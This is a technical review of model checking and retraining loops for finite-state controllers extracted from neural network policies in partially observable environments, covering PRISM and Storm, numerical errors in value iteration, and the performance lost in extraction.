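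A property can also have a deadline. In the platelet model, Gross found a 2.9 percent probability that the blood bank runs out of stock within 200 steps under the trained policy. The checker computes this by applying the third rule 200 times, starting with probability 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere. When a system runs indefinitely and failure remains possible from every reachable state, failure eventually happens with probability 1, so a query without a deadline returns 1 for good and bad policies alike.

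Carr and colleagues asked for the probability that a robot reaches its goal without first hitting an obstacle. The equations are the same, except that *x*_*s* = 0 in every obstacle state.

For the expected cost of reaching a goal, let *c*_*s* be the cost of a step from *s*. The expected cost is 0 at the goal and otherwise

*e*_*s* = *c*_*s* + Σ_*s′* P(*s′* | *s*) *e*_*s′*

If each step counts as 1 and the controller always turns correctly, *e*_junction = 1. In the corridor, *e* = 1 + ½*e* + ½ × 1, so *e* = 3, and the expected number of steps from the sign is 4. If the controller sometimes enters the trap, the expected number of steps to the goal is infinite, because some runs never reach it. The engineer can instead compute the expected number of steps to reach either the goal or the trap, which is still 4.

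### Models with open choices

If the composed model leaves some choices open, the checker computes a maximum or a minimum over them:

*x*_*s* = max_*a* Σ_*s′* P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *x*_*s′*

or the same with min. The requirement `P<=0.01` then means that the maximum is at most 0.01, so it holds however the choices turn out. For the controller with no entry for node "left" at the junction, the two versions give the range from 0 to 1/2 found in the previous section.

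These equations can have several solutions. Suppose an agent can either wait in its current state or take an action that leads to the trap with probability 0.3 and otherwise to the goal. The equation for that state is *x* = max(*x*, 0.3), which holds for every number from 0.3 to 1. The correct answer is the smallest, 0.3, because an agent that waits forever never enters the trap. A linear program finds the smallest solution by minimizing the sum of all *x*_*s* under the condition that *x*_*s* ≥ Σ_*s′* P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *x*_*s′* for every state *s* and action *a*. It takes polynomial time, but most checkers use iterative methods by default because they tend to be faster in practice.

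### Properties of infinite runs

Some requirements concern what happens forever. In one task from Carr and colleagues, a robot on a slippery grid has to keep travelling between cells A and B without ever hitting an obstacle X. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events in time, this is

G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬X

G means "always", so G F A requires that from every point in the run, the run eventually visits A. No finite part of a run can establish this, so the checker cannot simply pick some states of the model as a target.

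It first translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the label of each state the run visits. Four automaton states are enough here, starting from "seek A":

| Automaton state | Reads A | Reads B | Reads X | Reads anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek A | seek B | seek A | failed | seek A |
| seek B | seek B | done | failed | seek B |
| done | seek B | seek A | failed | seek A |
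| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

A Rabin automaton also has a list of pairs (*L*, *K*) of sets of automaton states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits *L* infinitely often and *K* only finitely often. This automaton has one pair, with *L* = {done} and *K* = {failed}.

The checker then composes the automaton with the model, so each state becomes a triple of environment state, memory node and automaton state. Because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the model follows exactly one path through the automaton, and the probabilities of the runs stay the same. The controller doesn't observe the automaton's state, so its behavior doesn't change either.

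With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Such a set is accepting here if it contains a "done" triple and no "failed" triple. The probability that the formula holds is therefore the probability of reaching an accepting set, which the linear equations above give. In a model with open choices, the corresponding sets are end components, which are sets of states, with some of their actions, in which a run can stay forever and get from any state to any other. The checker computes the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

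Even a small repeated risk reduces the probability of satisfying these properties to exactly 0. If the robot has a 1/1000 chance of colliding on every round trip, it will eventually collide. It is therefore puzzling that Carr and colleagues report a probability of 0.98 on the 10 × 10 grid. Their controllers take action probabilities from a softmax layer, which gives every action a positive probability, so the robot should eventually wander into an obstacle. Perhaps very small probabilities became exact zeros before the check, or the check may have used the end components of the POMDP instead of those of the chain with the controller. In the second case, it would count runs that reach a region where some policy could continue forever, even if this controller would not.

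Adding the automaton multiplies the number of states by at most the number of states in the automaton. Carr and colleagues list 11,980 states for the 20 × 20 slippery grid. Combining the grid with an eight-node controller would give at most 95,840 states, and adding the four-state automaton would give at most 383,360. On the 10 × 10 grid, their whole procedure took 651 seconds using the automaton for both training and checking, compared with 281 seconds for the ordinary version.

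*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the complexity of checking decision processes as polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the size of the formula. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that a different kind of automaton avoids the double exponential for Markov chains. Safety requirements for controllers are usually short, so the model's size tends to matter more.

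### PRISM and Storm in practice

A PRISM model consists of modules, each with its own variables and commands. A command has an action label, a condition and one or more updates with their probabilities. Modules that share a label take that step together, so the engineer can write the environment and the controller separately and let the program compose them. Here is the corridor with the controller that always turns correctly:

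```
dtmc

module environment
  // 0 start, 1 sign, 2 corridor, 3 junction, 4 goal, 5 trap
  place : [0..5] init 0;
  side  : [0..1] init 0;   // 0 is L, 1 is R
  [begin] place=0 -> 1/2 : (place'=1) & (side'=0)
                   + 1/2 : (place'=1) & (side'=1);
  [sign]  place=1 -> (place'=2);
  [walk]  place=2 -> 1/2 : (place'=2) + 1/2 : (place'=3);
  [left]  place=3 -> (place'=(side=0 ? 4 : 5));
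  [right] place=3 -> (place'=(side=1 ? 4 : 5));
  [stop]  place>3 -> true;
endmodule

module controller
  node : [0..1] init 0;    // 0 is "left", 1 is "right"
  [sign]  true   -> (node'=side);
  [left]  node=0 -> true;
  [right] node=1 -> true;
endmodule
```

The checker finds nine reachable states: the initial state and the eight pairs in the previous section's table. The query `P=? [ F place=5 ]` returns 0.

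For an extracted controller with thousands of table entries, a script has to generate the commands. An alternative is the Python library Stormvogel, which *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) introduces with a children's board game. The user writes one Python function that lists the actions available in a state and another that returns the distribution over next states, and the library uses them to explore the states. Since the functions can contain any Python code, they could look up the controller's table or run the discretized network directly. A limit on the number of states stops an exploration that would otherwise never end, which might happen with a continuous hidden state.

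Storm can store the finished model as a sparse matrix, which lists every transition with nonzero probability, or as a decision diagram, which stores repeated structure only once. The board game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, and its diagram represents the transitions with 946 nodes. According to *A storm is Coming* (2017), sparse matrices are fast for small and moderately sized models, while diagrams can represent gigantic models, but operations on them are somewhat slower. Diagrams need regular structure to stay compact, and a table extracted from a network may have little of it. Storm can also merge states that behave identically, which removed 95 percent of the states in the board game.

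Storm's `apply_scheduler` function builds the Markov chain that results from applying a policy to a decision process. Volk and colleagues computed the policy with the best chance of winning the game, then used the resulting chain to find the probability that this policy picks all the cherries in time. That probability is 0.77, compared with 0.91 for the policy that maximizes it. An engineer can check an extracted controller against several requirements in the same way, after adding the memory node to the model's state so that the controller becomes a memoryless policy for the larger model.

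### Numerical errors

Most checkers solve the equations approximately by value iteration. They start with 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly replace each *x*_*s* with the value its equation gives. After *k* rounds, *x*_*s* is the probability of reaching the target within *k* steps. The values rise towards the correct answer, and the checker traditionally stops when they barely change between rounds. PRISM's default threshold for this change is 10⁻⁶.

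Value iteration can stop far from the answer if the values change slowly. For example, suppose the agent leaves a corridor with probability only 10⁻⁸ at each step, and a one-node controller then turns the wrong way half the time. The trap probability from the corridor is 1/2. In the first round, the junction's value becomes 1/2. In the second, the corridor's value rises from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁹. That change is below 10⁻⁶, so the iteration stops, and the controller wrongly passes a check that the trap probability is at most 0.01. If the criterion is relative change, the iteration stops after about a million rounds at 0.005, and the controller still passes. Solving the self-loop algebraically, as above, would avoid the error here, but longer loops can cause the same problem. Value iteration that starts from 0 approaches the answer from below, so stopping early always underestimates the trap probability.

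Haddad and Monmege brought this problem to wide attention in 2014 with *Reachability in MDPs*. In their example, a run enters one of two chains of states at random. At each further step it either advances or falls back to the start, each with probability 1/2. If each chain has 20 states, a run that has just entered one must advance 19 times in a row to reach the end, and the probability of doing so is about two in a million. The run is equally likely to end up at either end, so the correct reachability probability for each is 0.5. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports that on a 41-state model of this kind, PRISM returned about 0.194 and the checker MRMC returned 0. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) give a five-state example for which both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248 instead of 0.75.

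Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration as a remedy. It runs a second iteration from above, starting at 1 in every state except those that cannot reach the target. The correct answer always lies between the two values, and the checker stops only when they are close enough. In the slow corridor, the upper value hardly moves from 1, so the gap stays large. Closing it to 10⁻⁶ would take more than a billion rounds. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration took about 300,000 rounds.

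When a model has open choices, the checker first collapses each end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that leave it. Otherwise, an upper value could stay too high. For example, with the equation *x* = max(*x*, 0.3), an upper value that starts at 1 stays at 1 forever.

Newer methods also give error bounds and are often faster. On the board game, Volk and colleagues measured 0.018 seconds for one of them, optimistic value iteration, and 0.015 seconds for ordinary value iteration, so the error bound can add very little running time.

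Bounds also show when a threshold question is undecided. With a threshold of 0.01, the controller passes if the upper bound is at most 0.01 and fails if the lower bound is above 0.01. Otherwise, the checker should continue or report that the result is inconclusive. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) found that PRISM, Storm and mcsta did not appear to distinguish undecided results from passes and failures.

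Rounding can still produce a wrong verdict. Hartmanns tested the limit `P<=0.5` on a small model whose true probability is 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary 64-bit numbers cannot represent the difference, and Storm wrongly accepted the model even with a sound method selected. Hartmanns avoids this error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that an implementation of this approach is correct, from the mathematics down to low-level code. The implementation runs inside mcsta at a competitive speed.

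Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids rounding. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues extended the two-chain example with extra actions. For long enough chains, every implementation they tested with ordinary floating-point numbers gave wrong answers, while Storm's exact engine was correct but slower. Exact arithmetic is practical mainly for smaller models. It also needs exact input, but a softmax layer outputs rounded action probabilities that may not sum to exactly 1. The engineer should therefore convert them to fractions and rescale them before the check, and use the same probabilities when the controller runs.

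## Using failed checks to retrain the network or enlarge its memory

The model checker computes the failure probability from every pair of environment state and memory node, so when a controller fails its check, an engineer can see which pairs are likely to lead to failure. Carr and colleagues use these probabilities to decide whether to train the network on more data or extract a new controller with more memory. They then check the new controller and repeat the process.

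### Learning from an agent that sees the state

The loop starts with the fully observable problem, in which the agent sees the environment's state. This is an ordinary MDP, so Storm can compute a policy for it that meets the specification. Carr and colleagues run this policy, replace each state in the recorded runs with its observation, and train the network to predict the recorded actions. They used about 1,500 samples for a 4 × 4 Navigation grid, 4,500 for a 5 × 5 grid and 100,000 for a 10 × 10 grid. The networks matched 84 to 90 percent of the recorded actions. A perfect match is often impossible because the recorded action can depend on something the network never observes.

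This causes no difficulty in the corridor. The informed agent always turns the correct way at the junction, and the network can determine that direction from the sign at the start of each recorded run.

### Critical pairs and the entropy test

After a failed check, Carr and colleagues collect the critical pairs, which are the pairs (*n*, *s*) of node and state whose own probability misses a threshold. In their first version of the loop, from 2019, this threshold can differ from the specification's and can vary between states, so a controller that passes its check can still have critical pairs, for instance in states it seldom visits.

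They then measure how undecided the controller is at these pairs. The entropy of an action distribution μ is

H(μ) = −Σ_*a* μ(*a*) log_|A| μ(*a*)

where |A| is the number of actions. It is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. With four actions, an even split between two of them gives 0.5. The test uses the average over the set Crit of critical pairs:

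H(Crit) = (1/|Crit|) Σ_(*n*,*s*)∈Crit H(α(· | *n*, O(*s*)))

If the average is above a threshold η, the loop generates new data and retrains the network. If it is at or below η, the loop allows more memory, unless the controller has already reached its memory limit, in which case it retrains. The reasoning is that a nearly uniform distribution suggests the network is guessing in situations it rarely met in training. If the controller is confident but wrong, it may have too few nodes to follow the network's decisions. (The outline in the 2020 paper by Carr and colleagues has the rule backwards, but the rest of that paper and the 2021 version agree on the direction given here.)

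### From one node to two

Carr and colleagues illustrate the test with the earlier five-state example. A run is equally likely to start in *s*₀, *s*₁ or *s*₂, which all produce the observation "blue". The target is *s*₃.

1. The first controller has one node, node 0, and always goes up. It reaches the target only from *s*₂, so the check fails.
2. The critical pairs are (0, *s*₀) and (0, *s*₁).
3. The controller never varies its action, so the entropy is 0 at both pairs. This is below the example's threshold of 0.5, and the loop allows a second node.
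4. The new controller goes up at node 0 and moves to node 1, then goes down at node 1 and moves back. It passes the check.

The test works less well on a case in the example's training data. The informed agent produces three kinds of run: up and then down, down alone, and up alone. A network trained on one run of each kind goes up with probability 2/3 at the first "blue", so the entropy of its choice there is 0.92. If a controller with this first step failed its check, and its critical pairs were all at that step, the loop would retrain the network. But more runs of the same kinds would leave the probability at 2/3, since the informed agent's choice depends on which blue state it is in.

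High entropy can also come from a lack of memory. For example, a corridor network may always turn correctly, while the one-node controller extracted from it turns left or right with probability 1/2. If the trap probability must be at most 0.01, all six pairs are critical: the sign, corridor and junction pairs on both sides. With three actions, the entropy is 0.63 at the two junction pairs and 0 at the other four, where the agent can only walk forward. The average is 0.21, which is below η = 0.5, so the loop correctly adds a node.

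A two-node controller that remembers the sign can also come from a poorly trained network that turns at random. It has six critical pairs with the same entropies as before, so the loop again adds a node, although this network needs training. If the average covered only the junction pairs, it would be 0.63 in both cases, and the loop would retrain both networks. No threshold can separate the two cases, because the controllers have the same entropies in the same places.

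### Generating new data at the critical pairs

To retrain the network, Carr and colleagues start new runs in the critical states and adjust the policy that generates them. For an observation *z*, a linear program chooses one action distribution π(· | *z*) for all the states that produce *z*:

maximize min_*s* *p*_*s* over π(· | *z*), where *p*_*s* = Σ_*a* π(*a* | *z*) Σ_*s′* T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *p\**(*s′*)

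Here *p\**(*s′*) is the probability of success from *s′* computed in the last check, and the minimum covers every state *s* with O(*s*) = *z*. The program maximizes the success probability from the worst of these states, using a one-step lookahead that treats later values as fixed. To write it as a linear program, one adds a variable *t*, requires *t* ≤ *p*_*s* for every *s*, and maximizes *t*. For a trap probability, which should be low, the maximum and minimum are swapped.

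Suppose the one-node corridor controller always turns left. At the junction, it succeeds with probability 1 on side L and 0 on side R. If the new distribution turns left with probability *q*, these probabilities become *q* and 1 − *q*, and the smaller is largest at *q* = 1/2. The linear program therefore chooses *q* = 1/2, and the controller fails half the time on both sides instead of always failing on side R.

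In this case the adjustment would make the training data worse, because the adjusted policy turns the wrong way in half of the new runs, whereas the informed agent turned correctly every time. Carr and colleagues say only that the adjustment is likely to give better data, and they do not compare results with and without it. The 2020 version describes a simpler procedure that starts in the critical states and follows the informed policy unchanged.

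Where a run starts also matters. The network can learn the right turn from a corridor run that starts at a sign, but not from one that starts at the junction, because that run contains no sign. For networks trained by reinforcement learning, Carr and colleagues suggest starting episodes in critical states too.

### What the loop's measurements show

In the experiments, Carr and colleagues always ran ten iterations instead of stopping at the first controller that passed. On 5 × 5 versions of Navigation and the slippery grid, the number of critical states fell as the probability of success rose. Results usually improved little after the eighth iteration. Some critical states remained even when the probability of success from the start was close to 1.

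They also fixed the number of nodes at one, two or three and measured how the entropy changed as they added data from critical states. It fell in every case. Controllers with more nodes had lower entropy when the training set was large, probably because they followed a well-trained network more closely, but tended to have higher entropy when the training set was small. Adding memory too early can therefore make a controller more arbitrary, which supports training the network first when data are scarce.

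The 312 seconds for Navigation(5) divide as follows:

| Step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training and retraining the network | 205.77 | 66.0% |
| Extracting the controller and building the composed model | 80.21 | 25.7% |
| Finding critical pairs and testing entropy | 7.05 | 2.2% |
| Model checking | 2.23 | 0.7% |

The listed steps account for about 95 percent of the time. Over ten iterations, each check took about 0.2 seconds, so there is no reason to run fewer checks on a model of this size. As the environment grows, extraction, model building and checking take a larger share of the time.

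### Training with the specification automaton

For the robot that has to keep travelling between cells A and B, a critical pair of node and cell does not record where the robot is heading, but a cell halfway between A and B may be dangerous only on the way to B. In a variant of the loop, Carr and colleagues therefore combine the environment with the specification automaton before generating any data. The informed agent then also sees the automaton's state, and a critical entry is a triple of node, environment state and automaton state. New runs can start from the exact stage of the task at which the controller fails. The network still receives only observations, so it must infer the stage from its history.

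The variant raised the probability of success from 0.80 to 0.85 on the 4 × 4 slippery grid and from 0.89 to 0.91 on the 5 × 5 grid. In a delivery task on a 5 × 5 grid, it reduced the expected number of steps from 8.13 to 8.04. The larger versions of both tasks showed little or no gain. Navigation did not benefit either, as expected, because reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle has no intermediate stages to remember.

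Carr and colleagues report about 150 percent extra computation. In their results table, the increases for the delivery and slippery tasks are smaller, between 11 and 132 percent.

### Actions that gather information

An agent that sees the state has no reason to look for information, so the training data contain no examples of doing so. The problem appeared in RockSample, where a rover earns rewards by drilling good rocks. The rover cannot see which rocks are good, but it can check a rock and get a noisy reading.

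Suppose that drilling a good rock earns a reward of 10, drilling a bad one carries a penalty of 10, and a check carries a penalty of 1 and is always right. If a rock is good with probability 1/2, drilling it without checking earns 0 on average. Checking first and drilling only if the rock is good earns ½ × 10 − 1 = 4 on average. But an informed agent already knows which rocks are good, so it drills those immediately and drives past the others without checking. The network's training data therefore contains no checks.

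The loop cannot repair this by itself, because the new data come from the same kind of agent. The linear program is unlikely to help either, since it scores a check by how well the current controller performs afterwards, and that controller has never learned to use a reading.

Carr and colleagues worked around the problem by making the agent check the closest rock from time to time, a method they call far from optimal. With five rocks on a 5 × 5 grid, the extracted controller earned 15.0, compared with 19.2 for a conventional planner.

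Galesloot and colleagues train their networks to imitate a related method, QMDP, which weights the informed agent's values by the belief *b*:

Q(*b*, *a*) = Σ_*s* *b*(*s*) Q_MDP(*s*, *a*)

Q_MDP(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting with full information. For the rock above, a check has the value ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4, which happens to be correct. But doing nothing for one step with a penalty of 1 also gets the value 4, because the formula treats the state as known after any action. If the penalty for doing nothing were slightly smaller, an agent using QMDP would do nothing instead of checking. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that this weakness may explain their poor results on Intercept, where the agent has to find and meet another robot before it leaves the grid. They also tried a planner that takes the next observation into account, but it made no major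 difference.

Hudák and colleagues train the network without the informed agent, using reinforcement learning in the partially observable environment itself. This training can reinforce a check that leads to higher rewards, but only after the network has tried the check and followed it with the right decision during exploration.

### Training against the worst environment

With several possible environments, a failed check also identifies an environment in which the controller does badly. Lexpop, the method of Hudák and colleagues, uses this to train for hidden-model POMDPs:

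1. Choose a few members of the family at random, usually six, as the training set.
2. Train the network on the training set.
3. Extract a controller.
4. Use PAYNT to find the member in which this controller does worst.
5. Add that member to the training set and return to step 2, until time runs out.

The network keeps its weights from one round to the next. Between rounds it trains for only 25 to 150 iterations, depending on the benchmark, because longer training would leave time for fewer rounds and could overfit the network to particular members.

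Lexpop divides 256 parallel simulators among the training set, and each member gets 0.4 times as many as the one added after it. With many members, the newest gets about 154 simulators, the next 61, then 25, 10, 4 and 2. Older members get less than one, so the network trains on roughly the last six and has to retain what it learned from earlier ones.

Hudák and colleagues compared this selection with random selection on a drone benchmark with 3,200 members. Training on random members was unstable, and the extracted controller's worst-case value was far below the network's average on its training set. Training on worst-case members was steadier, the gap was smaller, and the controller's worst-case value was considerably better. Part of the gap arises because the two values cover different sets of environments, but the controllers' worst-case values can be compared directly.

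Random selection does badly, probably because it often misses the hard members. If 1 percent of the members are hard, ten random choices include a hard one only about 10 percent of the time, whereas a search for the worst member is likely to find one in the first round.

Galesloot and colleagues use a similar loop for robust POMDPs, where each transition probability lies in an interval. Their new environment replaces the previous one instead of joining it. Each iteration computes a QMDP policy for the current environment, trains the network to imitate it, extracts a controller and evaluates it against the worst probabilities. The linear program mentioned earlier then picks the next environment T̂ from within the intervals:

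maximize Σ_*s*,*n*,*a*,*s′* T̂(*s′* | *s*, *a*) α(*a* | *n*, O(*s*)) V(*s′*, δ(*n*, O(*s*)))

V is the controller's worst-case expected cost from each pair, and δ gives the next node. The sum counts every node equally, even one the controller never occupies in state *s*. The chosen environment may therefore exploit a weakness that doesn't matter in actual runs.

The benefit varied between benchmarks. The table gives the median worst-case expected cost over 20 runs, so lower is better. Both versions used a three-level bottleneck, but one trained throughout on a fixed environment from the middle of the intervals.

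| Benchmark | Worst-case selection | Fixed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 102.95 | 105.91 |
| Avoid | 20.19 | 18.83 |
| Evade | 37.96 | 36.64 |
| Intercept | 79.71 | 110.47 |

Worst-case selection helped a lot on Intercept and a little on Aircraft, but did slightly worse on the other two. Galesloot and colleagues also tried a new random environment in every iteration, which gave very poor results on Avoid. They defend worst-case selection as reliable, since an engineer can't know in advance which fixed environment will work.

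This loop spends most of its time evaluating controllers, whereas checking took less than 1 percent of the time in the loop for a single POMDP. On Aircraft, this loop took about 10,600 seconds, compared with 2,500 for the version with a fixed environment.

All of these loops look for faults in the extracted controller and then retrain the network. If extraction has lost information the network had, the critical pairs or the worst environment may point to a fault that only the controller has. Galesloot and colleagues warn that a faulty extraction leads to an uninformative worst case.

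### Sound but not complete

The loops are sound because they accept a controller only after it passes a check. Bad training data, a misleading entropy test or a poor choice of environment can waste time, but cannot make a failing controller pass. In Lexpop, the check covers the whole family, including members outside the training set. For robust POMDPs, the computed cost is at least as high as the true worst-case cost, so if the computed cost is within a limit, the controller meets that limit in every allowed environment.

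Repeated attempts do not weaken the model checker's result either. If an engineer scored 50 controllers by simulation and kept the best, part of its score would probably be luck. A model checker does not rely on sampling, so a controller that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as well supported as one that passes on the first.

None of the loops is guaranteed to find a suitable controller when one exists, because that controller may need more nodes than the limit allows or an action that never appears in the training data. Galesloot and colleagues say that a loop like theirs would converge to a local optimum if every new controller improved on the last and every new environment was the worst one for the current controller. They cannot guarantee that each controller improves, because retraining the neural network may produce a worse one.

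A retraining loop can get stuck on the two versions of the corridor, in which the same sign calls for opposite turns. A controller that is perfect in one version always enters the trap in the other. If each new environment replaces the last, training can switch between the two versions forever, and the worst-case trap probability stays at 1. Training equally on both versions does not solve this, because a controller that is perfect in one and always wrong in the other has the same average trap probability, 1/2, as one that turns at random. The random controller is safer, since its worst case is 1/2 instead of 1, but training on the average does not favor it.

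The loops therefore need a stopping rule. Carr and colleagues limit the number of iterations, and their 2019 version also stops when progress becomes too small. Galesloot and colleagues allow at most 50 iterations and keep the best controller found. Hudák and colleagues stop after an hour. If a loop stops before any controller has passed, the engineer cannot conclude that none exists, and no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether one does.

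## How much performance the finite controller loses

In the newest measurements, the extracted controller performs at most a few percent worse than the network on most problems with a single environment, provided the extraction method suits the problem. The loss is larger when one controller has to work in a family of environments.

### Problems with one environment

Hudák and colleagues trained recurrent networks on seven POMDPs, using ten random seeds for each. From every network they extracted one controller with Alergia and another with a SIG. They estimated the networks' values by simulation and computed the controllers' values exactly. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the ten results. Higher values are better in every row. Negative values are costs, and the last three rows give probabilities of reaching a goal.

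| Benchmark | States | Network (simulated) | Alergia controller (exact) | SIG controller (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
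| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On the two largest benchmarks, the loss is small and the extraction method hardly matters. The probability falls from 0.61 to 0.58 on drone-2-8-1 and by at most 0.01 on evade-n17. The method matters much more on network-5-10-8, where the cost is almost 10 percent higher with Alergia's controllers than with the recurrent networks, but only about 1 percent higher with the SIG's. The SIG also did significantly better than Alergia on rocks-16, network-3-8-20 and intercept-16. On the other three benchmarks, the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

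The SIG controllers had only three nodes, the most that Hudák and colleagues allowed, while Alergia's averaged between 4 and 20. Three nodes can be enough because the action also depends on the current observation, which often contains most of the relevant information. A three-node controller can still be complex, and the one for evade-n17 has a table with 474,000 rows.

A small drop in success rate can be a large relative increase in failure rate. On intercept-16, the networks' average success rate rounds to 1.00, so they failed in at most about 0.5 percent of runs, while the controllers fail in roughly 1 or 2 percent. A typical controller would therefore not meet a specification that allowed failure in at most 0.5 percent of runs, though the network might.

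### Comparing a simulated value with an exact one

Only the network's value is estimated from simulations, so a small difference between it and the controller's value may be sampling error. Hudák and colleagues ran 512 simulators in parallel, which usually gave more than 2,000 runs per network. With 2,000 runs, an estimated probability near 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.011. Averaging over the ten networks reduces this to about 0.004. The loss of 0.03 on drone-2-8-1 is therefore too large to be sampling error, but the difference of 0.01 on evade-n17 could be mostly rounding.

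The simulations also stopped after 600 steps and counted any unfinished run as a failure, whereas Storm's calculation has no step limit. Suppose a network reaches the goal with probability 0.64, but 3 percent of all runs get there only after step 600. The simulation gives 0.61, so a controller with an exact value of 0.61 seems to have lost nothing when it has lost 0.03. The limit can only make the loss look smaller on the three benchmarks that measure a probability, but it could make the loss look smaller or larger on those that measure a cost or a reward.

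Some of the difference in value may also come from how forbidden actions were handled. The simulator replaced them at random when running the networks, whereas Hudák and colleagues removed them from the policy before extraction.

An engineer can test for the first two problems, sampling error and the time limit, by also simulating the controller under the same limit. Hudák and colleagues did this and found that the controllers' simulated values were close to their exact ones, so these two problems probably distort the table very little.

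### Families of environments

Hidden-model POMDPs are harder because the agent has to work out which environment it is in as well as which state. In one family of environments with moving obstacles, Hudák and colleagues found a clear gap between the network's average value on its training environments and the controller's worst value over the whole family. Part of this gap comes from comparing an average with a worst case. In another family, avoid-large, the gap widened as the network improved.

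To find the cause of the loss in avoid-large, Hudák and colleagues removed the discrete layer from the SIG, so that the network passed its continuous hidden state directly from one step to the next. The modified network learned to imitate the same kind of policy and matched the original network's value on the same environments. The imitation training was therefore good enough, and they conclude that the memory limit causes the loss.

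This experiment is useful, but it changes two things at once, because continuous memory can store more than ten nodes can and is also easier to train. A higher node limit should help if the controller has too few nodes, but it may do little if the SIG has trouble learning to use discrete memory. Alergia's results give some reason to suspect that the limit is not the only cause of the loss. Alergia had no fixed maximum, yet its controllers for avoid-large averaged only 4.4 nodes, compared with 8.8 for the SIG, and the two methods' worst-case values were about the same. Training SIGs with 20, 50 and 100 nodes on the same recordings would help to distinguish the two explanations.

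### What more nodes can achieve

In principle, the loss in a reachability probability can be made as small as desired by using enough nodes. Suppose a network reaches its goal with probability 0.9. Every successful run takes finitely many steps, so for some number *d* the network succeeds within *d* steps with probability at least 0.899. A controller with one node for each possible history of up to *d* steps can copy the network exactly for that long, so it also reaches the goal with probability at least 0.899, whatever it does afterwards.

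This argument doesn't work for staying safe forever, because the controller might enter a trap at step *d* + 1. But Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some policy stays safe forever with probability greater than α, then some finite-state controller does too.

The proof uses the set W of beliefs from which the agent can stay safe with certainty. From any belief outside W, every policy has probability at least η of reaching a bad state within |S| steps, where η > 0 is fixed and |S| is the number of environment states. The probability of staying safe and outside W for *k*|S| steps is therefore at most (1 − η)^*k*, which tends to zero as *k* grows, so almost every run that stays safe forever enters W at some point. For a large enough *d*, the probability of entering W within *d* steps is greater than α. The controller copies the original policy until the belief enters W, then switches to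 a finite-memory policy that is certain to stay safe.

Neither argument gives a practical controller, because the number of histories grows exponentially with *d*. How well a controller with only a few nodes performs has to be measured by experiment.

Carr and colleagues varied the maximum number of nodes and plotted the best controller's performance from ten rounds of training at each size. Most of the curves level off between six and eight nodes, and the one for the 4 × 4 Navigation grid levels off at about two. These node counts assume that their ambiguous symbol B_h means the number of nodes. Memory made a large difference in RockSample with eight rocks on a 7 × 7 grid. The best one-node controller drilled no rocks and drove straight to the exit for a reward of 10. With more memory, the reward rose to 19.5.

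A flat curve could mean that the controller performs as well as the network, or that the extraction failed to make use of additional nodes. Carr and colleagues do not report the networks' own scores, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown.

The information a controller's nodes store can matter more than the number of nodes. Carr and colleagues also tested controllers with hand-designed node updates. With either two or eight nodes, these reached the goal safely with probability 0.92 on the 5 × 5 Navigation grid and 0.83 on the 10 × 10 grid. The extracted controllers reached 0.95 and 0.85.

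### Earlier results on Atari games

In 2018, Koul and colleagues measured the loss by inserting three-level bottlenecks into networks that played six Atari games. They tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes for each game, and the ranges below cover all four.

| Game | Original network | After inserting bottlenecks | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed |
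| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 |

Pong's score recovered completely, and Boxing's did in three of the four cases. Inserting the bottlenecks cut Breakout's score by at least 89 percent, and fine-tuning restored it to only about half its original level. Space Invaders recovered to 79 percent of its original score at best.

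A shortage of codes can't explain these losses, because the Breakout networks used fewer than 2,000 of the vast number available. Larger bottlenecks did not consistently help, and the best final score in Breakout came from the smallest pair of bottlenecks.

Koul and colleagues traced the losses in both games to poor reconstruction in rare situations, such as the missed fire button in Breakout. Danesh and colleagues later extracted a machine for Space Invaders that scored 1,820, the same score as the network here. This suggests the problem was how the bottlenecks were trained, not a need for continuous memory.

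The six games differ in how much a rare mistake lowers the score. In Breakout, one missed button press ends all further scoring, so the fault showed up in the average score. A rare mistake that lost only a few points would hardly have changed the average. Safety checks often concern such rare situations, so a small loss in average score is weak evidence that the controller handles them as the network would.

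### Direct planners in 2021

The model checker needs a complete model of the environment, so an engineer could use that model to search for a controller directly. Training a network first is worthwhile only if it leads to better controllers or controllers for larger problems.

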